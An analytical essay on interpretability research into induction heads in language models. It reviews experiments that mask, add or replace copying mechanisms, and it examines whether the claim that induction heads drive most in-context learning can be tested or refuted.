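In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (first released as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, with the same settings as the Pythia models. They trained one model normally. For the other, they excluded the tokens that literal induction can predict from the training loss. A token was excluded if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the context.

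In the Harry Potter passage, the second "Mrs" still counts towards the loss, but the "D" after it does not, because "Mrs D" has occurred before, and neither does the rest of the name. The model still receives all these tokens as context. This rule excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens from the loss.

To test copying, Şahin and colleagues repeated sequences of 25 random tokens and checked whether the models predicted the last token of the repeat. By the end of training, the masked model's accuracy was 66 percent below the ordinary model's. As a control, they trained a third model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, this control model copied correctly 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the masked model. The loss of copying therefore comes from which tokens were masked,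 though the researchers did not train the control model to the end.

The masked model also had fewer high-scoring heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, and most of them did so in a sudden early rise. Only one head did so in the masked model, and its score rose gradually. In two more pairs of models, trained from other random seeds on different hardware, the ordinary models had 8 and 9 such heads and the masked models had 1 and 2.

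Many of the heads that still matched prefixes no longer copied. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the masked model, six lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The masking rule could explain this. The loss counts only where the next token has not followed the current one earlier in the context, so the model does best by finding the tokens that did follow it and making them less likely. A head that does this has to attend to the same tokens as an induction head, so it would also get a high prefix-matching score.

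Some of the remaining prefix matching may predate training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the same model at its random initialization. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores rose most were among the top five at the end of ordinary training, and scores also rose for two of the masked model's final top three. Models learn previous-token heads for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word, so some later heads may move towards prefix matching even when training doesn't reward copying.

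### Trying to remove the heads directly

Şahin and colleagues turned to masking after several attempts to suppress induction heads directly failed. They first penalised high prefix-matching scores on random sequences during training. The model learned to avoid prefix matching on those sequences but still did it on natural text.

They then applied the penalty to the training text itself. Prefix-matching scores fell on both natural text and random tokens, but the model could still copy random tokens. Its heads had learned to read the information one position away from the usual target, which is possible because earlier layers can carry a token's identity to a neighbouring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped copying. Anyone who counts induction heads by that score alone would have concluded that this model had lost them.

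Researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters and reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. The model developed about three times as many induction heads as with ordinary training. It kept learning new ways to copy as long as copying reduced the loss.

### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Masking hurt performance most on tasks where the answer was in the prompt. Of these tasks, the masked model did worse on all but one of those with a statistically significant difference. In picking the first of three listed items, for example, the ordinary model was right 94.9 percent of the time and the masked model 19.1 percent.

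Şahin and colleagues were more interested in tasks where the model has to supply the answer itself, such as giving a country's capital. They tested 34 of these tasks with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance and the model can copy it. They therefore ran every task a second time, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

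| Kind of task | Ordinary model | Masked model | Ordinary, answer withheld | Masked, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, such as capitalising (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
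| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The masked model seems to do better than the ordinary one when the right answer is withheld from the examples, but that version of the test favours it. Its training taught it to avoid tokens that had followed the current token before, and here the earlier answers are always wrong. This can matter a lot in sentiment classification. There are only two labels, positive and negative, so withholding the right one means that every example carries the wrong one. In a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the masked model's score rose from 28.8 percent on the standard version to 86.7 percent with the answer withheld, while the ordinary model's fell from 61.9 to 20.6 percent. Less informative examples are unlikely to have made the masked model so much better at judging sentiment, so it probably avoided the label it had seen and chose the other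 one.

Word forms and translation give the fairest comparison, because withholding the answer makes almost no difference there. The masked model did better on both. For example, it gave the right past tense 78.2 percent of the time, against 55.3 percent for the ordinary model. A tendency not to repeat earlier answers could still help the masked model a little, so these results are stronger evidence that the ability survived masking than that masking improved it. Translation accuracy was very low in both 1-billion-parameter models, though the larger pair did better (9.6 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the masked one).

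The timing also suggests that improvement does not depend on a sudden growth of high-scoring heads. With the answer withheld, the ordinary and masked models started to improve at about the same point in training. In the two extra pairs, accuracy stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then rose in both models. If the growth had to come first, the masked models should have improved later or not at all.

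The token-loss difference, by contrast, rose to 0.45 in the ordinary models by step 1,600 of the extra runs and then settled at 0.42, close to the value Olsson and colleagues reported. In the masked models, it stayed near zero and then turned negative. But when Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only from tokens that literal induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The early jump in this measure therefore mostly reflects the start of literal copying.

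### Which heads survived the masking

If an "induction head" is a head that scores high on random tokens, a model can learn few-shot tasks of this kind with very few induction heads, and without the sudden increase in their number that occurs in ordinary training. These results don't show that it needs none, because one head still scored above 0.8 and the masked model kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy.

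The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary models learn these tasks in the same way. When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from the ordinary model, its accuracy fell almost to zero, but the masked model lost less from this kind of ablation. A model prevented from using one mechanism may develop another, while ordinary models may still depend on the first.

A defender of the wider meaning could also reply that the rule masks only exact repeats of a pair. A model translating "my brother" is still rewarded for predicting "frère" after "mon", so training encouraged fuzzy induction as much as before. The heads that perform it could have remained while the literal ones disappeared.

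Şahin and colleagues checked for some of the heads such a defender might have in mind. Function vector heads developed in the masked model, and removing them hurt performance on these tasks more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores. Heads with high concept copying scores also developed, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. The researchers describe these concept heads as causally important too, but the ablation they describe covers only function vector heads. They do not measure heads that match rhymes or translations, or test directly for symbolic induction heads. Since the symbolic induction score and the function vector score identify nearly the same heads in Llama-3.1 70B, someone who accepts symbolic heads as induction heads could treat the function vector result as support for their view.

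A stricter model comes closer to testing fuzzy induction. Its training left out a token if a similar pair had occurred earlier, with similarity measured between the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. This masked 52.5 percent of the tokens. Accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent, about half the ordinary model's. The drop might mean that near matches matter, but the model had also lost more than half of its training signal, and it translated better than either of the others (7.9 percent). Embedding similarity mainly catches pairs such as "National" with and without a space before it, and would usually miss a rhyme or a shared role in a sentence. The stricter model therefore doesn't test most of what the wider meaning covers.

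### Adding practice at copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports the reverse experiment. The researchers added short copying exercises to ordinary training text for models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. An exercise preceded about half of the natural passages at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

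In one comparison dataset, the second half of each exercise ran backwards, and in another, the direction was random. A fourth model of each size saw only natural text. All four trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so they used the same amount of computation. This makes it fair to compare them as ways of using that computation, but the exercises replaced some natural text, and a model trained on them could do worse because it saw less of that text.

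The abstract says that the exercises "reliably" increased induction-head activity, but the counts support this only for the two smaller models. The researchers took the top 2 percent of heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models of this size, and counted how many had positive scores. The paper calls these copy scores, but they measure prefix matching. In the best-performing version at each size, the count rose from 3 to 5 in the smallest model and from 7 to 8 in the middle one, but fell from 12 to 6 in the largest. The score is an average of attention after a softmax, which is always above zero, so the researchers must have used some rounding or cut-off to count a score as positive. These small differences could depend on that choice.

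More practice at copying did not make the models better at few-shot tasks. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best of the largest models trained with copying exercises scored 24.3 percent, and the one trained on natural text alone scored 24.2. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest natural-text model was clearly the best. Only some of these tasks have their answers in the prompt, so the average mixes any effect on copying with any effect on other skills. The exercises also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, though the larger models were affected less.

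### Having the heads and relying on them

The researchers then removed the highest-scoring head from every layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simple tasks. The figures in brackets are the changes after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Training data | 130 million parameters | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
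| With forward copying | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With backward copying | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

At every size, the natural-text model lost the most. The paper concludes that a model can have strong induction scores even if its performance doesn't depend on the heads that produce them. The clearest case comes from the smallest models, in a test of different amounts of practice. The model trained on forward copying had three heads with scores above 0.5 and the natural-text model had two, but removing the top heads lowered the first model's accuracy by 4.9 percent and the second's by 22.6 percent. These figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17 percent.

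Among the largest models, the natural-text model had more heads with positive scores, did better on the simple tasks, and depended more on its top heads. All three results fit the idea that induction heads help with in-context learning. The largest models are therefore a weaker example, since the model with more heads didn't rely on them less.

A small loss after ablation can also mean that other heads can do the same job. The researchers suggest that the exercises spread induction over several heads. The ablation removed only one head per layer, so others in the same layer could have taken over. The result shows that a model does not rely on those particular heads, but the model may still rely on induction.

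Under the narrow meaning, training can produce high-scoring heads without improving performance on few-shot tasks, at least in the two smaller model sizes. This counts against using the number or strength of such heads to measure in-context learning. A defender of the wider meaning could reply that random tokens teach only literal matching, whereas natural text also gives a model practice with synonyms, translations and parallel sentences. If fuzzy heads account for most in-context learning, replacing natural text with random repeats should not help and could do harm. The study scored heads only on forward and backward copying of identical tokens, so it doesn't show whether or how fuzzy heads changed.

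### Giving the model a separate way to copy

Most of a transformer's information about what to copy has to pass through its output layer, which turns the final vector into logits. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component beside this layer that copies directly from the context. It compares the final vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, much as an attention head does, and uses the results to give each token that has already appeared a probability. If a token has appeared several times, its probability is the sum of the probabilities at those positions.

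The model then mixes this copying distribution with its ordinary prediction:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_ordinary(v) + λ p_copy(v), where λ = c(1 − s)

In this formula, c is the probability that the output layer assigns to an extra vocabulary entry meaning "copy", and s is the share of attention that the copying component gives to a dummy position meaning "nothing here to copy". Suppose c is 0.8 and s is 0.25 at the second "Mrs", so λ is 0.6. If the ordinary prediction gives "D" a probability of 0.1 and the copying component gives it 0.9, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. The usual training loss is enough for the model to learn when to copy and what to copy, without labels for copying.

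Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and for each one they trained an ordinary model on the same data with the same settings. The component adds about 0.5 percent to the parameter count of the largest model. They used three designs, one with layers that attend to the whole context, one with layers that attend only to the last 256 tokens, and one with both kinds of layer.

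They then ran the 1.7-billion-parameter models on random sequences repeated once and counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3. When the sequence and its repeat totaled 128 tokens, the models with the copying component had 4 induction heads out of 768 heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Labeling the top 2 percent of heads as induction heads would have given 15 in every model and hidden this difference.

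Even so, copying improved. The full-context and mixed models with the component predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary full-context model got worse as the sequences grew. At 2,048 tokens its loss was higher than guessing evenly among all tokens would give, although it had trained on contexts twice as long.

The count covers only the ordinary attention heads, so it does not show that the models learned to copy without induction. To copy a random sequence, the new component must point to the token that followed the earlier match, and it then raises that token's probability. It would pass Olsson and colleagues' behavioural test if anyone included it. It may even replace the second head in the textbook circuit, because something earlier in the model still has to mark "D" as preceded by "Mrs". The natural reading is Godey and Artzi's conclusion that the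 component takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads.

The benefits extended beyond copying. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt, rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Most of the gain came from a task in which the missing word has often appeared earlier in the passage, but the models also predicted tokens better where they hardly used the copying component. On a set of long few-shot tasks, accuracy rose from 20.7 to 28.3 percent in the full-context model and by about 14 points in the other two designs. Copying can also help on these tasks, so they don't measure more abstract learning separately.

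Godey and Artzi attribute these gains mainly to a better training signal, not to the loss of induction heads. In their account, the ordinary output layer discards most of the information about a model's errors before it reaches the layers below. When they blocked the extra signal from the copying component, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read text one byte at a time, whose vocabulary is small enough to avoid this problem, did not benefit at all.

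Under the narrow meaning, these models therefore have about a third as many induction heads, yet they are better at the task that defines an induction head. The number of high-scoring attention heads is not a reliable measure of how well a model copies, and it is even less reliable as a measure of how well a model learns from examples.

Someone who prefers the wider definition could argue that the attention heads, freed from literal copying, now specialise in fuzzy matching. The copying component might also do some of this, since the final vectors it compares can represent meaning as well as token identity. Godey and Artzi's analysis of induction heads tests neither possibility, because it uses only random tokens and does not ablate any heads. Both they and Şahin and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could look for fuzzy-matching heads by running translation or rhyme prompts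 through each pair of models and ablating whichever heads attend to the near matches.

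## Whether the claim about in-context learning can be refuted

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models. Several later experiments count against this, but a defender can often reply that the experiments tested the wrong heads. That reply is sometimes fair, but if it is always available, no experiment could show that the claim is false.

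### The argument in steps

Olsson and colleagues set out six lines of evidence separately. Put together as one argument, they run as follows:

1. An induction head is any head that does prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens.
2. In small attention-only models, such heads work through the two-head circuit, and removing them eliminates almost all in-context learning, measured by the token-loss difference.
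3. In models of every size with at least two layers, these heads form during the same short stretch of training in which most of the token-loss difference appears. If a change to the architecture lets the heads form earlier, the improvement comes earlier too.
4. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that meet the definition also translate and match abstract patterns.
5. The circuit from the small models could do this if it compared abstract features instead of tokens.
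6. No measurement shows large models departing from small ones, so the same mechanism is probably at work in both.
7. Therefore, circuits with the same or a similar mechanism, which complete patterns by exact or near matches, do most of the in-context learning in large models.

The argument has a gap between steps 4 and 7. Step 4 shows that some heads that pass the random-token test also do fuzzy induction. Step 7 covers every circuit that does fuzzy induction, including any whose heads fail the test. The timing evidence in step 3 does not cover those heads, because it counts only heads with high scores.

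Suppose that the high-scoring heads in some model do 20 percent of its in-context learning, and that heads which match by meaning but score low do another 40 percent. The conclusion is then true, although the only heads anyone counted account for only 20 percent. Even if researchers ablated the high-scoring heads and measured their share as zero, the conclusion could still be true, provided the other heads did enough.

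Step 7 does require "the same or similar mechanism", which would rule out a head that matched by meaning in some unrelated way. But Olsson and colleagues could not check the mechanism in models with MLPs, so in practice this requirement did not exclude any heads.

### How they rated their own evidence

Olsson and colleagues call their overall case relatively strong but not conclusive, and they rate it by model size.

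| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The most famous claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has the weakest evidence. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the large models. They rate the experiment with a changed architecture as weak evidence for these models, say the three example heads show only that the claim is plausible, and describe the step from small models to large ones as an analogy.

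The remaining evidence is the timing. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the high-scoring heads appeared. Over 75 percent of the final difference formed during this period, and Olsson and colleagues remark that one might "naively" credit induction heads with all of it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives reasons to doubt that induction heads cause most in-context learning in large models. The study had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the formation of induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could look simultaneous when they were not. The models may also have learned at that point how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. And the mechanisms could change later while the in-context learning score stays at 0.4,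 so the evidence is better for the moment when the heads form than for the finished model.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still attribute the ablation evidence to the attention-only model. They say the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same core principle of retrieving tokens "based on repeated subsequence matches". That wording fits literal repeats better than rhymes or translations, so it is more cautious than step 7.

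### Three versions of the claim

The claim can mean at least three things, depending on which heads count.

On the score version, high scorers on repeated random tokens do most of the in-context learning.

Under the circuit version of the claim, heads that use the identified circuit produce in-context learning. They can apply the circuit to tokens or to learned features, such as the sound at the end of a line. In both cases, an earlier component records information about one position at the next position, and the induction head compares that record with the current position.

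On the similarity version, any head counts if it attends to something similar earlier in the text and copies it.

| Version | Test for membership | Finding that would refute it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | High prefix-matching and copying scores on repeated random tokens | A large model keeps most of its in-context learning when these heads stop doing induction | For few-shot accuracy, the evidence from larger models is against it. For the token-loss difference, these heads matter more than function vector heads, which does not yet amount to "most" |
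| Circuit | The key describes what came before the attended position, and the query looks for the same thing at the current position | The heads that do most of the work choose where to attend in some other way | Well supported in small attention-only models, almost untested as a claim about "most" in large ones |
| Similarity | Attends to something similar and copies it | None, until someone fixes a measure of similarity | Not testable as it stands |

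The score version has the clearest test, and heads can fail it. In the study by Chen, Ying and colleagues, for example, the ten heads that carry a user's opinion scored no better than chance on copying. The evidence against this version comes mainly from ablations that spare function vector heads and from models that learned few-shot tasks with very few high-scoring heads. Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations in October 2026 and found the same overall pattern.

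To refute the circuit version of the claim, researchers would have to find the heads that matter most for in-context learning in a large model and show that those heads locate their targets by a different mechanism. They would need to decide in advance whether GPT-2's position-based mechanism counts as the same circuit. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could widen the definition afterwards to include it.

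"Most" also needs a definition, because a model can depend heavily on several groups of heads at once. Wessel's function vector gave Gemma 2-2B 86 percent accuracy on the ABA pattern without any examples. Accuracy was 65 percent with the seven symbolic induction heads removed and 13 percent with the nine retrieval heads removed. By that measure the retrieval heads contribute the most, but they only look up a token after earlier heads have determined the rule. A drop in accuracy after a head is removed shows that the model needs that head, but it doesn't measure how much of the task the head performs.

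### When anything counts as similar

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small's name movers copy "Mary" by attending to it from the final "to". For this to be induction, the final "to" would have to be similar to "When", the token before "Mary". The two words have little in common, but the name of the person who gets the drink comes right after both. If that counts as a similarity, the name movers are induction heads.

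The same trick lets nearly every head that copies count as an induction head. A head's attention scores rank the earlier positions, and we can call this ranking a measure of how similar the current token is to the token before each position. By that measure, the head always attends to whatever followed the most similar token. Even a head that just copies the previous token would qualify, if we defined the most similar token as the one two places back.

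A measure chosen in advance would exclude some real heads. Luger and colleagues found one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends more strongly between things that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

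In the residual stream, a country and its cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. The head's query and key weights change this to −0.47. If similarity meant closeness in the residual stream, this head would clearly fail the matching half of the definition. But similarity has no fixed meaning here, so the head could still pass, with "comes from somewhere else" as the relation it matches on.

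Summaries of the research also use such loose wording. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an induction head as comparing the current token with earlier ones and attending to the token after one that is "sufficiently similar". This is fine as an informal description, but it doesn't specify what kind of similarity is meant or how much is enough.

### Function vector heads

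One finding about function vector heads can count both for and against the claim. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the few-shot accuracy in larger models to these heads rather than to high-scoring induction heads, while Yang and colleagues say that nearly the same heads perform induction over abstract variables. The measurements do not conflict, and the two groups disagree only about what to call the heads.

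Yin and Steinhardt's result counts against the score version of the claim, because most function vector heads score too low on random tokens to qualify as induction heads. It counts in favour of the similarity version, since a head that finds the last item of an earlier line and passes on its role has found something similar and copied something about it. Whether it supports the circuit version depends on how the heads find that item. Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests that they attend to the same position in an earlier line rather than to whatever followed a matching symbol, which is some evidence of a different circuit.

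The name "symbolic induction head" does lead to predictions that could fail. If these heads pass on a rule, their output should still work in a prompt with different tokens. Wessel ran models on ten examples of a rule and moved the heads' output into a prompt with one example of the same rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA rose from 60 to 83 percent, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, output from prompts with unrelated tokens gave only 69 and 52 percent of the effect, so in those models the heads also carry something tied to particular tokens.

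These experiments test what the heads pass on. The results would be the same if the heads found their targets by a method unrelated to induction, so the experiments support the word "symbolic" better than "induction".

### A head that selects answers

A harder case is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects answers and, more generally, copies whatever the model has marked as relevant. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, a query feature for giving an answer matches a key feature for "correct answer" on one of the options, and the head copies that option's label.

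The head is an induction head under the similarity version of the definition, since it finds earlier content that fits what the model is about to write and copies it. We can't yet tell whether it qualifies under the score version, because Luger and colleagues do not report its score on random tokens. We might expect a low score, as random tokens contain no answers or speakers, but other heads have scored high on random tokens while doing something more abstract on real text.

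The circuit version gives the most useful answer. It requires an induction head's key to describe what came before the attended position. Olsson and colleagues stress that information about the attended token itself is "quite irrelevant" to where the head attends, and matters only for what it copies. The rhyming head qualifies because its key feature, a line break after an "ee" sound, describes what came before. The answer-selection head copies in much the same way but doesn't qualify, because its key feature describes the option itself as correct.

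I would not count this head as an induction head, and Luger and colleagues do not call it one either. This verdict is provisional because the study does not trace where the "correct answer" mark comes from, and an earlier head might have moved it from the previous position.

They acknowledge that they can claim little, because they have no written description of the head's job that they could check every example against to find the ones that don't fit. They can only observe that a small sample fits a loose template, such as "attends to something similar and copies it."

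### The rival explanation

An induction head is one kind of composition head, meaning a head that depends on an earlier head's output. Olsson and colleagues think the most compelling alternative to their conclusion is that, above some model size, other kinds of composition head might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. This could happen if all composition heads form in the same window of training, since large models have many more heads than small ones and so have room for other kinds.

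This is an alternative only if the other composition heads are not induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that the induction circuit and the circuit for names have the same two-stage structure, in which one head writes information and another reads it. Previous-token heads write for induction heads, and duplicate-token heads write for name movers. The paper also describes "content movers", which have induction scores between 0.15 and 0.45 and respond to earlier patterns without copying them perfectly.

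If a "similar mechanism" just means that one head writes information that another reads, then name movers and content movers are induction heads too. Finding that these heads account for most in-context learning would then confirm the claim, when it should support a rival explanation and refute the claim. The circuit version excludes name movers, because they don't attend to a position on the basis that it follows a match.

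### In defence of a wider category

All three of Olsson and colleagues' example heads pass the random-token test, including the one that translates, so they did not have to stretch the definition to include it. They insist that the comparison "is not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition". The abstract behaviour is a further finding about some heads that already meet the strict definition. Including heads that show only the abstract behaviour would stretch it.

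Widening a category can also be good science. Lightning and the spark from a rubbed glass rod looked unrelated until experiments showed that both are electrical discharges. This shared mechanism, which people could test for, justified using one word for both in a way that mere resemblance would not have.

Feature-level circuits may provide such a mechanism. The rhyming head has the same structure as a literal induction head, with sounds in place of tokens. If that description is right, removing the feature for "a line break after an 'ee' sound" from the keys should stop the head from attending to that line break. Adding the feature to a different line break should make the head attend to it.

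A feature's label can be too broad, however. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links "776" to "1" in "1776". Its features suggested that it would do the same for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried all of those years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986. A feature-level account of a fuzzy head therefore needs testing on inputs that were not used to write it.

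There is also evidence that the textbook circuit can work without identical tokens. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained transformers on sequences of random vectors. The last vector is a transformed and noisy version of an earlier one, and the model has to produce a transformed version of the vector that followed the earlier one. No vector repeats exactly, so the model can identify the earlier vector only by its correlation with the last. The models developed a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer, and the scores for both rose close to 1 just as the loss dropped.

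Gonon and colleagues then froze the trained attention layers and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests the circuit was not tied to the original data.

This shows that a transformer can learn "the same circuit over inputs that are only similar" and that researchers can detect it. But every sequence is designed to contain exactly one match, and the task rewards only finding it, so we can infer little about how much of a language model's in-context learning works this way.

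Another defence is that induction heads are already a model example of a falsifiable claim. The web page *Case Study: Induction Heads* grades them against 27 criteria borrowed from several sciences and calls the result the strongest mechanistic claim in interpretability. It passes them on falsifiability because the concept predicts that a head will attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and that this pattern will be "absent or diffuse" on text without repeats.

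Those predictions could fail, and the second one does fail for the translation head, which has a clear attention pattern between sentences in different languages even though most of the words do not repeat. The successful test result therefore supports only a claim about copying repeated sequences, which is the scope the page states. A definition that includes fuzzy heads would need a different prediction in place of the second.

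### Thresholds set in advance

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a falsifiable claim needs a stable component, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. By their standards, explanations based on attention alone are not falsifiable, reproducible or predictive. Claims about induction heads that rely only on the prefix-matching score would not meet these standards, because the score measures only attention.

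*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists "this head is an induction head" among claims that are meaningful but nobody can strictly verify. McCann proposes writing an explicit specification of what the model computes and comparing it with the model on four measures, with thresholds fixed before the analysis. McCann did not apply these measures to induction heads, but the last column of the table suggests how one could.

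| Measure | McCann's threshold | Applied to an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| How far the specification's predictions differ from the model's (average KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | Replace the head with a rule that attends to the token after each match, and compare the model's predictions |
| How far the weights differ, ignoring differences that do not affect behaviour (mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | Compare the weights with those that the specified circuit requires |
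| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Above 0.99 | Predict the effect of cutting each link from an earlier head |
| Correlation between predicted and measured losses from removing a component | Above 0.99 | Predict the loss from removing each head in the circuit |

In Redwood's tests on a two-layer model, the textbook circuit recovered 35 percent of the induction heads' effect, so it would have failed if the researchers had required a hypothesis to recover 90 percent. Only one refinement would have passed, with 91 percent, and it did so by leaving open what several of the heads do.

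Some of McCann's results met their thresholds without testing anything. The specification came from the trained model's weights, so the comparison of weights could not fail. Both correlations were also bound to be nearly perfect, because the method of prediction is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Only the comparison of predictions was a real test within one model, and its divergence was 1.74 times the threshold. When McCann used one model to predict effects in others trained from different random seeds, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

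Research on induction heads can be circular. If researchers choose heads for their attention on repeated random tokens, those heads cannot then fail a test of that attention. The test has to use a different measure or different text.

A test of the claim also has to include other heads. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks researchers to show, within tolerances set beforehand, that interventions inside a proposed circuit reproduce its effect and interventions outside it do not. Xu removes random heads from the same layers for this reason. If removing them did as much damage as removing the chosen heads, the damage would not be evidence that the chosen heads play their supposed role.

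None of this makes a vague definition precise. Nobody can specify a head that matches by similarity without first stating what counts as similar.

### Stated assumptions

A measured effect supports a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold, which economists call identification assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers should list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. Lin and Liu found no section listing such assumptions in the ten interpretability papers they checked. They also had two people check 30 papers, who found none either, but they worked from abstracts and basic details, which is a poor way to look for a section in the main text.

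The usual causal argument about induction heads is that removing high-scoring heads lowers in-context learning, so induction must be responsible for it. This argument requires at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The heads do nothing else that the task needs | The drop overstates the role of induction |
| Other heads do not take over when these are gone | The drop understates it |
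| The group includes every head that does induction | The drop understates it |
| The measure captures the kind of learning that the claim is about | The result may concern something else, such as literal copying |

Yin and Steinhardt effectively tested the first assumption when they left the function vector heads intact, and it mattered a great deal in larger models. The versions of the claim differ on the third assumption. Under the score version, anyone can check whether a head was left out, but the similarity version has no list of the heads that belong in the group, so a defender can explain away any small drop by saying that the important heads were still in place.

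Olsson and colleagues met some of these requirements in 2022. They label their evidence as causal or correlational and discuss how the timing could mislead. They also state that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, they would have expected some of the improvement in the changed-architecture experiment to come early and the rest at the usual time.

### Moving a head's role to another prompt

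Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks what evidence shows that a head has a particular role. Researchers usually rely on three findings: removing the head harms a task, a classifier can read information about the task from the head's output, and putting the output back repairs the harm. Quirke adds the harder test of whether the head's output makes the model do the same task in a different prompt.

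One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did well on the first three tests when the model had to add and subtract clock times. Restoring the head's output over the prompt undid 82 percent of the harm from removing it. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Output from another subtraction prompt raised it even more, by 1.34, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt and not an instruction to add.

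Quirke ran the transfer test with its controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed all four tests. This doesn't prove that no such head exists. The method detected a known function vector when the prompt left the task open. The vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent in that case, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

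A literal induction head needs a different version of this test because its output represents a specific token rather than an operation. At the second "Mrs" it passes on "D", and adding that output to another prompt should only make "D" more likely. The head's role lies in how it finds the token, which a researcher could test by adding the mark "preceded by Mrs" to an arbitrary token in a new prompt that ends in "Mrs". If the head uses the textbook circuit, it should attend to that token and copy it. As a control, adding a mark for some other word should not have this effect. For the rhyming head, the researcher would move the feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

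Symbolic induction heads pass on something like an operation, so Quirke's original test suits them. Wessel's experiments come close to that test. Given an unfinished line and no examples, Gemma 2-2B tended to repeat the first item when the patches came from an ABA prompt and the second when they came from an ABB prompt. These patches included the retrieval heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B, patching only the symbolic induction heads from prompts with unrelated tokens gave 36 percent accuracy on ABA and 37 percent on ABB.

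In those experiments, though, the new prompt contained either no examples or one example of the same rule, so the patch never had to override a different rule. Wessel did set the two rules against each other when searching for the heads. Patching Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head shifted the difference between the two answers' logits by 7.4 with ten examples in the prompt, and by 0.9 with one. A shift of 7.4 could well change the model's answer, which Quirke's test requires.
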